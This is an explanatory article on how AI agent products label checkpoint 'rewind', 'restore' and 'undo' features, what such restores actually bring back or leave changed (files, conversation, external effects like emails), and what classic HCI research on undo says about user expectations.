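# Rewind, restore and time travel: what the labels on AI agent checkpoints lead people to expect

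## What are agent checkpoints, and what do products call going back to one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using tools to edit files, run commands or send messages. It takes many of these steps without a person choosing each one. Some steps go wrong, so many agent products save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a record of some part of the state of a session, which is one stretch of work with the agent. Returning to a checkpoint is generally called a restore, but products label it rewind, restore, undo, revert or rollback, and one toolkit for building agents offers "time travel".

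Any of these words could mean returning everything to an earlier moment, but the commands behind them often restore less: some of the files, the conversation, or the agent's internal record of its progress. Users who don't know this beforehand can't plan around it, and may rely on something having been undone when it wasn't. The label, meaning the word or icon on the control that starts a restore, is often the only description people see before using it. Does it lead them to expect more than the command restores?

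### What an agent changes while it works

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The model reads the conversation so far, reasons about the next step and selects a tool. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. Bui points out that such an agent can run any shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), overwrite files and start programs that keep running.

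Suppose a user asks an agent to add a sign-up form to a website. The agent edits three files in the project and installs a software package, which writes files elsewhere on the computer. It starts a test server and leaves it running. It adds a column to a database hosted by another company, then sends a test email to check that the form works. Each step also adds to the conversation, which the model uses to decide what to do next. This one request has changed the conversation, files inside and outside the project, a running program and two remote services.

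OpenDev keeps the full conversation and a log of file changes, both of which could help a user go back. Restoring from them would not stop the test server or recall the email. An external effect is a change outside what a checkpoint records, such as that email, a payment or an edit to a remote database.

### What a checkpoint records

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a checkpoint in general terms. They treat an agent system as a set P of components that change independently, such as the main agent, helper agents, the conversation and the project's files. A checkpoint stores the state of each component in a subset K of P. Restoring it returns the components in K to their saved states. A component outside K may keep its current state, restart, or come back from another source. The restore does not change the outside world, W.

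In this model, restoring a checkpoint does not change W, even if the checkpoint holds every component of the agent system, so that K equals P. A restore can also produce a combination of states that never existed together, such as yesterday's files with today's database. The coverage of a restore is the set of changes it reverses.

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and sorted them by the main kind of state each one restores. Some save framework state: the conversation, the agent's place in a workflow, intermediate results and pending steps. Coding agents more often save workspace state, which is mostly the project's files. Many do this with a hidden second copy of Git, the standard program for recording versions of code. The broadest checkpoints save the state of a whole operating system or virtual machine, including memory and running processes. E2B, which rents out isolated cloud computers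 for agents to work in, offers this kind.

Products also differ in when they save checkpoints. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves one between steps of a workflow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves one before each message from the user. E2B saves one when a developer's program triggers it. "Go back one checkpoint" can therefore mean going back a single tool call or an hour's work.

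Checkpoints serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. After a crash, the agent can resume from the latest checkpoint. After a mistake, the user can return to an earlier one to discard what came later. Products have many names for this second use. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, graded the public evidence on 38 coding-agent harnesses and other agent runtimes, and found checkpoint-and-resume documented for 37 and some form of rollback or undo for 34.

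The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of rollback. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, workflow rollback makes up for a multi-step task that stopped halfway, and external-effect rollback undoes a payment or a deletion that has already gone through. The survey found external-effect rollback the rarest in practice. None of the products whose wording is compared below makes this distinction in its labels.

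### Programmers at a terminal or in an editor

Most of the commands are meant for people who write software, and their makers assume some technical knowledge. Cursor, for instance, tells users that checkpoints are no substitute for Git.

In Claude Code, the command for going back to a checkpoint is `/rewind`. It opens a list of the messages the user has sent. After the user picks one, a menu offers actions that Anthropic labels "Restore code and conversation", "Restore conversation" and "Restore code". The user therefore sees "rewind" on its own before seeing "restore" followed by what will be restored.

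Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, has a `/rewind` command with a similar menu, but it uses different verbs for conversation and code. Google's *Rewind* lists options to "Rewind conversation", "Revert code changes" or do both. A second command, `/restore`, is off until the user enables it in a settings file. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it restores the files and the conversation together and then proposes the agent's original action again. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that Google has moved individual developers and free users to a successor, while business customers and holders of paid keys keep access to Gemini CLI.

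GitHub Copilot, an assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, gained checkpoints in the VS Code editor with the July 2025 release. GitHub (2025) presented them as a way to restore "workspace state and chat history". The control is labelled "Restore Checkpoint". A separate "Undo" button reverses edits that the user has not yet accepted and leaves the conversation unchanged. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* lists these and other recovery actions by scope in a table. One row covers external services, for which the user must find the service's own recovery controls.

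In the terminal version of Copilot, `/undo` and `/rewind` are two names for the same command, and GitHub's *Command-line commands* lists them on one line with one description. The user can rewind the conversation alone or restore files too. GitHub's instructions contradict themselves about whether restoring files keeps the user's own later edits. The edits survive according to the main text but disappear according to a boxed warning. If GitHub's own instructions are inconsistent about what the command covers, users will probably struggle to work it out from the word "rewind" alone.

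Cursor, a code editor built around an agent, also had a "Restore Checkpoint" button, according to its November 2025 documentation. A user of the later version 3 wrote on the company's forum that they couldn't find the feature. The reply in that thread, *Cursor 3*, describes a back-arrow icon with no text label that appears when the pointer passes over an earlier message.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has the most terms for going back. In its editor, each message adds a marker to the chat with a "Restore" button that rolls back both the agent's file changes and the conversation. A "Revert" button above the input box undoes only the latest turn's file changes, as Kiro's *Checkpoints* explains. In the terminal version, `/rewind` opens a new branch of the conversation from an earlier turn, and Kiro's *Rewind* warns that files stay as they are. The editor calls the same function "Fork conversation",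 according to a newer Kiro page. The terminal version also has an experimental `/checkpoint restore` command, and Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes a soft mode that keeps newly created files and a hard mode that deletes them.

Aider, an open-source agent for the terminal, is the simplest case. It stores each of its edits as a Git commit (a saved version), and its `/undo` command discards the last one. Aider's *Git integration* says the command will "instantly undo any AI changes that you don't like".

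### People who build an app by chat

Replit users describe an app in ordinary language, and an agent writes and hosts it. They may never read the code, and may not know that the app's data is stored in a database, separate from its files. The button for returning to a checkpoint is labelled "Rollback to here". Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* compares checkpoints to "save points in a video game" and describes each one as a complete snapshot that includes the database's contents. But by default, a rollback does not change the database. To restore it as well, the user has to select "Database" under "Additional rollback options", and this restores only the development database, not the one the live app uses.

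The programmer and the app builder may have the same wrong expectation, but the programmer can check it by inspecting the files with Git or querying the database. Someone who built the app by chat mostly has to rely on looking at the app or asking the agent.

### Developers who build agents, and companies that run them

LangGraph's users write programs that contain agents, so they meet its terms in documentation and code. LangChain, the company behind it, uses "time travel" as the heading for two operations. "Replay" runs the workflow again from an earlier checkpoint. "Fork" starts a new branch from a checkpoint after the developer changes the saved state. In both cases the later steps run again, including calls to outside services, and may give different results. LangChain says the function for making a fork "does not roll back a thread", since the original history stays intact. Developers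 perform these operations by calling functions such as `get_state_history` and `update_state`, so "time travel" is mainly a heading in the documentation rather than the name of a control. These developers also choose the words that users of their own products will see, and they may reuse LangGraph's terms.

Anthropic also has a guide for people building on its agent software, titled *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. The title includes what is being rewound, which the name of Claude Code's own rewind command leaves out.

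Large companies buy recovery tools for agents that act across many business systems. Rubrik, a data-backup company, announced one called Agent Rewind in August 2025. Rubrik's *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025) describes a log that traces each action to the prompt that caused it, and a control that lets staff "rewind to a safe and recent recovery point". Customers can tell from the name that the product deals with agents' actions, but not which systems it can restore.

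### The labels side by side

| Product | Label | Object it names | Wording as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `/rewind` | None | September 2026 |
| Claude Code, menu | "Restore code", "Restore conversation", "Restore code and conversation" | Code, conversation | September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | `/rewind`, `/restore` | None | August 2026 |
| Gemini CLI, menu | "Rewind conversation", "Revert code changes", or both | Conversation, code changes | August 2026 |
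| Copilot in VS Code | "Restore Checkpoint" | The checkpoint | November 2026 |
| Cursor | "Restore Checkpoint" | The checkpoint | November 2025 |
| Kiro, editor | "Restore", "Revert" | None | November 2025 |
| Kiro, terminal | `/rewind` | None | May 2026 |
| Aider | `/undo` | None | November 2026 |
| Replit | "Rollback to here" | None, only a point in the history | August 2026 |
| LangGraph | "Time travel", "replay", "fork" | None | November 2026 |
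| Rubrik | "Agent Rewind" | The agent, not what changes back | August 2025 |

Only the menus in Claude Code and Gemini CLI list what will change, and users reach those menus after choosing a command that does not include this information. The label "Restore Checkpoint" identifies the saved record but not its contents, so it helps only users who already know what a checkpoint contains.

The same verb can mean different things in different products. A programmer who learns `/rewind` in Claude Code and then types it in Kiro's terminal will get the old conversation back but not the old files. There is little agreement beyond "revert", which applies to files in both Gemini CLI and Kiro. The products also change quickly, and the wording in the table comes from dates up to 15 months apart, so some of it has probably changed.

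The text around the labels often makes stronger claims than the labels themselves. Google's tutorial *Manage sessions and history* has a section on "How to rewind time", likens the feature to Ctrl+Z, and describes the combined option as restoring everything "to exactly how it was". According to Google's reference text, the same command does not cover the user's manual edits or changes made through the shell. Kiro's launch post, *Never lose your way*, likens a restore to "time travel for your development session" and says it rolls back "everything", which the post then defines as the agent's file changes and the conversation. Even that definition is too broad by Kiro's own account, because its checkpoints do not track files that the agent changes by running a shell command.

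## What does restoring a checkpoint bring back, and what does it leave changed?

A restore can only bring back what the system saved beforehand. Claude Code copies individual files just before the agent edits them, while OpenDev records the whole project folder. LangGraph saves the state of a workflow but no files. Some research systems save both the files and the running programs from the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment where it works.

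Suppose the sign-up form from the earlier example now works, and the user asks the agent to shorten it and let the team know. The product saves a checkpoint at this message. Then:

1. The agent edits `signup.html` with its editing tool.
2. The agent runs a shell command that changes `settings.json`.
3. A subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job, edits `help.md`.
4. The agent emails the team to say that the form has changed.
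5. The user opens `signup.html` in another program and corrects a phone number.

The user now decides the longer form was better and restores the checkpoint. All three files were in the project folder before the checkpoint, and the agent had not edited any of them earlier in the session.

### Copies of files made before each edit

Claude Code's checkpoints cover changes made with its Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools. Anthropic says the software backs up a file before one of these tools modifies it. Restoring a checkpoint deletes files the tools have created since that point and returns files they modified to their earlier content. In the example, `signup.html` goes back to the longer form.

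The user's corrected phone number disappears too, because Claude Code restores the whole file as it was before the correction. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe this case, but it does state that checkpoints normally leave out edits made outside Claude Code, unless they are to files the session also modified. If the phone number had been in a file the agent never edited, the correction would have remained.

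`settings.json` keeps its new contents after a restore, because the shell command bypassed the editing tools and Claude Code made no backup. But if an editing tool had already modified the file in the main conversation, a restore would reverse the shell command's change as well. Whether a user can reverse a shell command therefore depends on what the agent did to the file earlier, which few users will have kept track of.

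`help.md` also stays changed. Subagents use the same editing tools, but Anthropic says Claude Code usually doesn't capture their edits in the session's checkpoints. The documented exception is a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground. Anthropic tells users to reverse other subagents' edits with Git.

Claude Code also skips linked files, which are folder entries that point to a file stored elsewhere or give the same file a second name. The package manager pnpm and some tools for managing configuration files routinely create such links. After the restore, Claude Code shows a warning with the number of files it skipped. Versions before 2.1.216 followed the links and changed the files they referred to.

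Claude Code keeps file snapshots for only a session's 100 most recent checkpoints, and by default it deletes all of a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one. Going back to a checkpoint whose snapshots are gone can fail with the message "No files were restored".

The menu offers to restore code only if Claude Code captured a file edit after the chosen message, which gives users one clue about what a restore covers. If the agent had worked entirely through shell commands, the option would be missing. Here it appears because of the edit to `signup.html`, but choosing it reverses only one of the agent's three file changes. Anthropic describes a warning for linked files but none for changes made by shell commands or subagents.

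### A hidden Git repository

OpenDev has two ways to undo file changes. The first is a log of up to 50 operations, which stores the earlier content of each file that the agent's tools change. An undo reverses the latest operation. Bui points out that this log doesn't record the side effects of shell commands. For example, `npm install` can rewrite `package-lock.json`, the project's list of exact package versions. OpenDev therefore also keeps a hidden Git repository in the user's home folder, separate from the project's own history.

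Whenever an agent step modifies files, OpenDev records the state of the project folder in this repository and saves the record's identifier with the session. When the user types `/undo`, OpenDev compares the current folder with the saved record and restores the files that differ. Because it compares the files' contents, it can undo changes made by an editing tool, a shell command or a subagent. It should restore all three files in the example. SourceCraft, whose coding assistant runs in VS Code, also uses an auxiliary Git repository, separate from the project's Git configuration.

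With this wider coverage, users can lose more of their own work. The comparison doesn't distinguish the user's changes from the agent's, so `/undo` would remove the corrected phone number. It would probably also remove a hand edit to a file the agent never touched, which Claude Code would leave alone. Bui doesn't discuss hand edits, but this follows from how the restore works.

OpenDev's hidden repository follows the project's ignore list, which tells Git what to leave out. Programmers often use this list to exclude folders of installed packages and settings files that contain passwords. If `settings.json` were on the list, an undo would leave its change in place. After an `npm install`, an undo could restore the file that records package versions but leave the newer packages installed, so the two would no longer match.

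Restoring files may also not undo changes to Git's history. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a research system that restores an agent's workspace folder. If that folder is a Git repository, a rewind brings back the old files but leaves the agent's commits in the project's history. This applied to only 2 of the paper's 82 tasks, but programmers commonly start a coding agent in a repository's top folder. The system also doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions.

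### A saved workflow that runs again

A LangGraph checkpoint contains only the workflow's own data. Restoring one cannot undo what the agent's commands did to the computer, as Dong, Du and colleagues note in *DeltaBox* (2026).

To replay from a checkpoint, LangGraph loads the data saved there and continues from that point. According to LangChain, it doesn't repeat the earlier steps because it already has their results. The later steps run again, including any requests to outside services.

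In the example, all three files are still changed when the replay begins. The agent starts shortening a form it has already shortened, and nothing in its data shows that it has done this before. If it reaches the email step again, the team gets a second email.

Resuming from a checkpoint can repeat more work than the developer wants. By default, LangGraph treats a nested workflow as a single step, with no checkpoints inside it. To redo the last part of that workflow, the developer has to run all of it again, which repeats every outside request it makes.

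Steps can also repeat when nobody has chosen to go back. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks with fixed programs that made no calls to a language model. LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed work after the test abruptly killed the program, but not when it paused for a person's answer and then continued. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had outside effects, although its documentation says restoring a checkpoint won't do this.

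Khan also tested going back to a point where LangGraph had asked for an answer and giving a different one. In all five releases tested, the framework saved the new answer but never used it. A developer who went back to change "approve" to "reject" could therefore still get the approved outcome. These tests show that such failures can occur, but not how common they are in practice.

### A snapshot of the whole sandbox

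Sandbox snapshots have the widest coverage. Saving only the conversation misses changes to the operating system. A full snapshot captures them, but *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that products don't take one every turn because the overhead is too high. The paper's system, also called Crab, monitors the operating system to determine how much each checkpoint needs to save. According to Khan, it also gives a restored agent stored copies of the model's earlier responses, so that the agent doesn't repeat actions it has completed.

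DeltaBox reduces the work of making a checkpoint by saving only what has changed since the last one. It takes a checkpoint after the agent finishes an action, while the agent waits for the model's next response. DeltaBox freezes the layer of storage that holds the latest file changes and adds an empty layer for later ones. It also makes a frozen copy of the agent's running program, including its memory. A restore shuts down the current program, switches the files back to the saved layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy.

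In tests by Dong and colleagues, their system took 1.86 milliseconds on average to restore a checkpoint, compared with about 425 milliseconds for E2B's sandbox software running on their own server. Their system restores files and memory together because, if it restored only the files, the program's newer memory might rely on file contents that are no longer on the disk. The restored agent continues from just after the checkpoint, "entirely unaware of the rollback".

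All three files in the example would revert, and the user's correction to the phone number would be lost if it had been made inside the sandbox. But DeltaBox is mainly for training agents and searching automatically through many possible solutions, where software decides when to restore a checkpoint. It isn't designed for a user working alongside the agent.

Even this kind of snapshot is incomplete. Dong and colleagues describe the goal as restoring the complete sandbox state, but DeltaBox's checkpoints exclude the operating system's kernel and any files outside the project repository that it manages. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo anything on remote services.

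Still, restoring more than the code can matter a great deal. *Returning to Development States* (2026) compared ways for a new agent to continue from saved progress. In one task, much of that progress was in a warehouse database. Agents with a full snapshot succeeded in four of five attempts, while agents that started from scratch failed all five, as did agents that received only a Git record of the code changes. In another task, the code changes were enough in all four attempts, and agents with full snapshots often ran out of budget. These are small numbers, but the database result shows that a project can have the right code and still lack something it needs to work.

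### What happens to each change

The table shows what happens when the user restores both code and conversation in Claude Code, returns to the checkpoint with OpenDev's hidden repository, or replays from the checkpoint in LangGraph. Results are marked "Documented" if product documentation or a paper describes them for that kind of change, and "Inferred" if they follow from how the method works.

| Change after the checkpoint | Claude Code | OpenDev | LangGraph | DeltaBox |
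|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits `signup.html` with its tool | Goes back (documented) | Goes back (documented) | Stays, and the step runs again (inferred) | Goes back (documented) |
| Shell command changes `settings.json` | Stays (documented) | Goes back unless Git ignores the file (documented) | Stays (documented), and the command may run again (inferred) | Goes back (documented) |
| Subagent edits `help.md` | Usually stays (documented) | Goes back (inferred) | Stays, and the step may run again (inferred) | Goes back if the subagent worked in the sandbox (inferred) |
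| Agent sends the email | Stays sent (inferred) | Stays sent (inferred) | Stays sent, and the agent may send another (inferred) | Stays sent (documented) |
| User corrects `signup.html` by hand | Correction lost (inferred) | Correction lost (inferred) | Stays, unless the agent overwrites it in the replay (inferred) | Correction lost if made in the sandbox (inferred) |
| Agent's record of the email | Gone (inferred) | Stays, since the restore covers only files (inferred) | Absent from the replay but kept in the old history (inferred) | Gone (inferred) |

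Most of the entries for the user's correction and the email are inferences. The documentation mainly describes what happens to the agent's own file edits, so users have to work out the rest.

### When the agent loses its record of the email

Restoring the conversation in Claude Code takes the agent back to a point before it sent the email. Claude Code also puts the user's original request back in the input box, ready to edit or send again. If the user sends it unchanged, the agent has no record of having already told the team, so it might send a second email. If the user asks whether the team knows about the change, the agent might wrongly answer no.

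Restoring only the code avoids this, because the conversation still contains the email. Ke (2026) argues for this kind of separation more generally in *Quine*. Ordinary rollback treats an agent's plans and lessons the same way as its changes to files and other resources. Ke wants "rollback without amnesia", which would reverse the effects of a failed attempt but keep what the agent learned from it.

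Another option is to keep a separate record that a restore doesn't erase. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that preserves its history of external effects, model calls and human involvement when it restores a checkpoint. Such a record would prevent a duplicate email only if the agent or the user checked it before sending.

A LangGraph replay can send an email a second time without the user asking again. The second email may be worded differently because the model writes it anew. Developers can guard against duplicates by giving each email an identifier and refusing to send the same identifier twice. Khan reports that LlamaIndex, another framework, tells developers to make any work before a pause safe to run again. This leaves the protection up to the developer, and users may have no way to tell whether an agent has it.

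### Why a restore cannot take the email back

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews how networked programs return to saved states after a failure. If one program's state shows that it received a message, the sender's state must show that it sent that message. So if the sender goes back to a point before it sent the message, the receiver must go back to a point before it received it. Otherwise, the system's records will include a message that was received but never sent.

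Rewinding the agent's conversation creates the same inconsistency, because the team has an email that the agent has no record of sending. Recovery software could fix a mismatch between two programs by rolling both back, but it can't roll back people who have read an email. Elnozahy and colleagues give two other examples of things that can't be rolled back, a printer that has printed a character and a cash machine that has paid out money.

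Recovery systems deal with this by making sure, before they release any output, that they can recover the state from which they send it, whatever fails later. The survey calls this the output commit problem. Solving it lets a program continue after a crash consistently with the money it has paid out or the messages it has sent.

That doesn't help our user, who wants to go back to before the email. The email is already in other people's inboxes. Dong and colleagues suggest three alternatives for remote changes that a restore can't reverse: transactions run by the remote service, delayed outputs and compensating actions. A delay would let the user cancel the email before it is sent. A compensating action is a new action that offsets the old one, such as emailing the team again to say that the longer form is back.

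### When going back exactly is possible, and when it does harm

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly, as part of a scheme that sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility:

- There must be a complete record of the earlier state, made before the action or available in a version history.
- Whoever is restoring it must already be able to write that state back without another person's help.
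- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

In Claude Code, `settings.json` fails the first condition because there is no backup. Database permissions would fail the second condition if the agent had removed its own access. A log might show the old permissions, but only an administrator could restore them. The email fails the third condition under every method, even if the mail service allows the sender to delete it. `signup.html` could also fail the third condition if the site was live and visitors had already used the shorter form.

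A restore can meet all three conditions and still destroy something valuable. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with an agent's edit followed by a legitimate edit to the same file. They compared three ways to restore the file. The first put back the whole saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, used the saved copy to separate the agent's changes from later ones.

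| Later edit | Put the whole file back | Only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In a different paragraph | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

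Each method gave the same result on all four test files, which differed only in their characters and line endings. The tests therefore show what each method does, but not how often people lose work. The corrected phone number is the same kind of case, and Claude Code's documented method of returning a file to its earlier content matches the one that erased later edits. A merge could have kept the phone number if it was in a different part of the page from the agent's edit.

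Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems outside ordinary files. In one database test, a tool created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. In a Git test, a contributor made a commit after the agent's, and the undo command removed the contributor's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The contributor's file remained on the disk.

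Waghmare and Sufi argue that a test of any restore should check whether later legitimate work survives as well as whether the mistake is gone. The restore in the database test would pass a check that only compared the result with the starting state. Adding a check for later changes stopped the undo, which protected the new row and the contributor's commit but left the agent's changes for someone to remove by hand.

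## What do people expect undo to do, and can any system do it?

Deleting a table that an agent created reverses the agent's action, but few users would choose it if they knew it would also delete a colleague's data. In *Giving undo attention*, Abowd and Dix (1992) studied editors that several people use at once, and argued that designers should treat undo as "a user intention to be supported by the system" instead of just a command to implement.

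In the system, undo is a function that turns one state into another, but a user who wants to undo something intends to get back to an earlier situation. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi point out in *Reflections on Undo* that any command can serve that intention. A writer can delete a mistyped letter, and someone who has moved a shape can drag it back. An agent's user can restore a checkpoint, use Git, edit the file by hand or ask the agent to put things back. The function can therefore work perfectly without doing what the user intended, as when a restore brings back the longer sign-up form along with the wrong phone number.

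Even "undo the last action" is ambiguous. Mancini, Dix and Levialdi (1997), in *Dealing with Undo*, give the example of someone who types a word, scrolls down and then chooses undo. The person's last action was scrolling, but the last change to the document was the typing. With an agent, "the last action" could also mean a single tool call, everything the agent did in its latest turn, or the user's own message.

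### The script model

Archer, Conway and Schneider proposed an influential way to describe undo in 1984. Mancini and colleagues call it the script model. It uses three lists:

- The user history contains everything the user has done, including each undo.
- The active script contains the commands that count towards the current document.
- The pending script contains the commands that undo has removed and redo could bring back.

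The document is always what the user would get by running the active script from the beginning. Here is what happens when someone types two words into an empty document, then chooses undo and redo:

| Action | User history | Active script | Pending script | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "hi" | type hi | type hi | Empty | hi |
| Type "everybody" | type hi, type everybody | type hi, type everybody | Empty | hi everybody |
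| Undo | type hi, type everybody, undo | type hi | type everybody | hi |
| Redo | type hi, type everybody, undo, redo | type hi, type everybody | Empty | hi everybody |

The document reads "hi" both after the first action and after the undo, but the undo has not restored everything about the program. Redo would now add "everybody", whereas after the first action it would have done nothing, because the pending script was empty.

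In many programs, a new edit after an undo empties the pending script, so a user who typed "there" instead of choosing redo could no longer recover "everybody". Microsoft Word 6 worked this way.

### Why undo cannot treat itself like any other command

Two expectations of undo seem reasonable:

- Any command followed by undo should have the same effect as doing nothing.
- Undo followed by undo should also have the same effect as doing nothing, so that people can take back a mistaken undo.

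Mancini and colleagues show that a system that fully meets both expectations can have at most two states. "State" here means everything that affects what the system will do next, including any record it keeps for undo, so the same command given in the same state must always have the same effect.

Take any state s0 and any two commands, a and b. Command a takes the system from s0 to a state sa, and command b takes it from s0 to sb. The proof compares two sessions:

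1. In one session, the user gives command a and then undo. The system must return to s0.
2. The user chooses undo again. The two undos should cancel out, leaving only the effect of a, so the system must now be in sa.
3. In the other session, the user gives command b and then undo. Again the system must return to s0.
4. The user chooses undo again. The two undos cancel out, so the system must now be in sb.
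5. In both sessions, the final undo started from s0. The same command in the same state must have the same result, so sa and sb are the same state.

Since a and b could be any commands, every command must have the same effect from s0. For example, typing "hi" and typing "bye" on an empty page would have to produce the same text.

One of the commands could be undo itself, so undo and every other command lead from s0 to the same state, t. Undo leads from t back to s0, and by the same argument, so does every other command. The system can only switch back and forth between s0 and t, like a lamp with one button.

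Gordon, Leeman and Lewis (1984), in *Concepts and Implications of Interactive Recovery*, had already found similar conflicts. Suppose a user makes two edits and then chooses undo twice. Both edits are gone if the second undo steps back further, but both remain if it cancels the first undo. Gordon and colleagues regard the two expectations as equally reasonable, but a single undo command can't satisfy both.

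They also explain why undo needs a record in addition to the document. Suppose a user changes every "a" to "b" and gets "bbcd". The original could have been "abcd" or "bacd", and the new text doesn't show which, so the program must have stored information about the original before the change.

### Separating the document from the full state

Many people who see the proof object that a program they use meets both expectations. Mancini and colleagues mention Word 5, where repeated undos switch back and forth between two versions of a document. If someone types a word and chooses undo, the word disappears, and a second undo brings it back.

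These users are thinking of the document, while the proof is about the full state of the program. After a user types a word and undoes it, the text is the same as before, but the full state has changed because the program now holds a record of the deleted word.

Mancini and colleagues write the set of document states as S and the set of full states as Sᵃ. A function called proj takes a full state and gives the document state within it. If s is the full state before a command c, and s′ is the full state after c and then undo, a workable undo has to satisfy only this condition:

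proj(s′) = proj(s)

Undo can meet the stronger condition, s′ = s, for ordinary commands, but only if the designer gives up redo. Restoring the system as if the command had never happened means keeping no record of the command, and redo depends on that record.

### What the proof means for agents

Most of the gaps in agent checkpoints come from missing backups or external effects, which are unrelated to the proof. The two-state result would hold even for a simple text editor with no internet connection, and it doesn't rule out a product that restores every file in a project.

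A restore that users can reverse can't return everything to its earlier state, because the system has to keep a record of what was undone. LangGraph's forks keep the original history, while a DeltaBox snapshot gives the restored agent no sign of a rollback. A product built on such snapshots could still let users reverse a restore if it kept the record outside the part it restores.

The mathematics also leaves out some features of agent sessions. Mancini and colleagues exclude collaborative and real-time applications from their models of particular undo systems because they think those need different notions of undo. In an agent session, the user and the agent may both edit the same files while other programs run. Replay also differs from redo in the model, which returns to the state that undo removed, because a replay runs the steps again and may end in a different state.

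In a text editor, it is fairly obvious which state the user cares about. With an agent, that state could include the files, a database, a running server and what the team has been told. A developer might define it as the files and conversation, and build an undo that restores both exactly. That undo would meet the developer's definition but still fall short for a user who also cared about the database.

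Partial restores also depart from the model. Mancini and colleagues define linear undo as a return to a state that has already occurred in the session. A restore that brings back old files and keeps a newer database is a linear undo of the files but not of the whole project.

Restoring the conversation also leaves an active script that no longer matches the current situation, because it removes the sent email from the script but not from the team's inboxes.

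### Undoing one action and keeping later ones

Linear undo reverses actions from the latest to the earliest, so to undo an old mistake, the user must also undo everything done since. Selective undo reverses one earlier action and keeps the later ones, but this gets complicated if a later action depends on the reversed one.

Suppose a programmer takes three steps:

1. Create a class called `Car`, a template for the cars in a program.
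2. Add a function called `fillTank` to that class.
3. Correct a spelling mistake in an unrelated file.

The programmer then decides that the program doesn't need the class. The first two steps come from Cass and Fernandes, in *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, who use them to show why `fillTank` makes no sense without `Car`. The possible undo methods treat the three steps differently:

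| Kind of undo | `Car` | `fillTank` | Spelling correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Removed | Removed | Lost |
| Script selective, which removes one step and keeps the rest of the script | Removed | Left without a class to belong to | Kept |
| Selective with a check for meaningless results | Kept, because the system refuses the undo | Kept | Kept |
| Cascading selective, which also removes steps that depend on the first | Removed | Removed | Kept |

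Cascading undo gives the best result here, but the software needs information about which steps depend on which. Cass and Fernandes describe a designer who renames a class from X to Y and then creates a function called `addYListener`. If the designer undoes the renaming, the function's name should probably change too, but the connection between the two names may exist only in the designer's mind.

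Going back to an agent checkpoint usually works like linear undo for the changes the checkpoint covers. The user chooses a moment and loses the covered changes made after it, including good ones. The three-way merge that Waghmare and Sufi tested is closer to selective undo, but it works on text, so it can't detect that a function in one file depends on a class in another.

### What people expected in experiments

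Wright, Monk and Harrison (1992) studied how people understood undo in Microsoft Word. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) report in *Alas I am Undone* that users of Word 5.1 couldn't always predict what undo would do, even though the program could go back only one step. Mancini and colleagues add that these were experienced users.

The difficulty was that people couldn't predict where Word would end one group of actions and start the next. Word treated a short run of uninterrupted typing as one action, and did the same with most visits to a dialogue box. This was still an improvement on earlier versions, which treated each typed character as a separate action. In those versions, someone who accidentally typed over a selected passage could undo only the last letter and couldn't recover the passage.

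Dix and colleagues give no participant numbers or error rates for this research, so it shows that experienced users can misjudge a simple undo but not how often they do. The same problem seems likely with agents, because a checkpoint before each message groups together everything the agent does in response. Word's users had typed the words themselves, while an agent's user may not have seen all the steps.

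In *Investigating the Granularity of the Undo Function in Human-Computer Interfaces*, Lenman and Robert (1994) ran three experiments on how much a single undo should reverse, one with a word-processing task and two with graphics tasks. Participants differed greatly in how they approached undo, and their approach also depended on the kind of action, but they expected to be able to undo almost every kind. If people expect the same of agents, they will expect checkpoints to cover more than most do.

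Cass, Fernandes and Polidore (2006), in *An empirical evaluation of undo mechanisms*, asked people to perform an undo themselves, without guidance, and compared the results with linear, script selective and cascading selective undo. People tended to take the dependencies between actions into account, as cascading undo does, and preferred this to the other two methods. The finding comes from a single application, but it suggests that people think about how their actions relate to each other rather than simply counting back through a list.

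Myers, Lai and colleagues (2015), in *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, found that the same person may want different rules in different cases. They interviewed nine Photoshop users, four of them professionals and five of them students. The researchers described a picture in which someone had drawn a star and made copies of it, then asked what should happen if the user selectively undid an earlier step:

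- If the user undid the drawing of the original star, all nine thought the copies should stay.
- If the user had recoloured the original star before copying it, and then undid the recolouring, eight of the nine expected the copies to change colour too.

Rerunning the script without the undone step would give the expected colours, but if that step had created the original star, the copies would disappear too. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their preference depended on the situation.

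These answers also complicate the result from Cass and colleagues. The copied stars depended on the original because nobody could have made them without it, yet no participant wanted them to disappear with it. People don't necessarily want undo to follow every dependency that software can detect. For example, if an agent uses a temporary file to produce a report, the user may well want to remove the file and keep the report.

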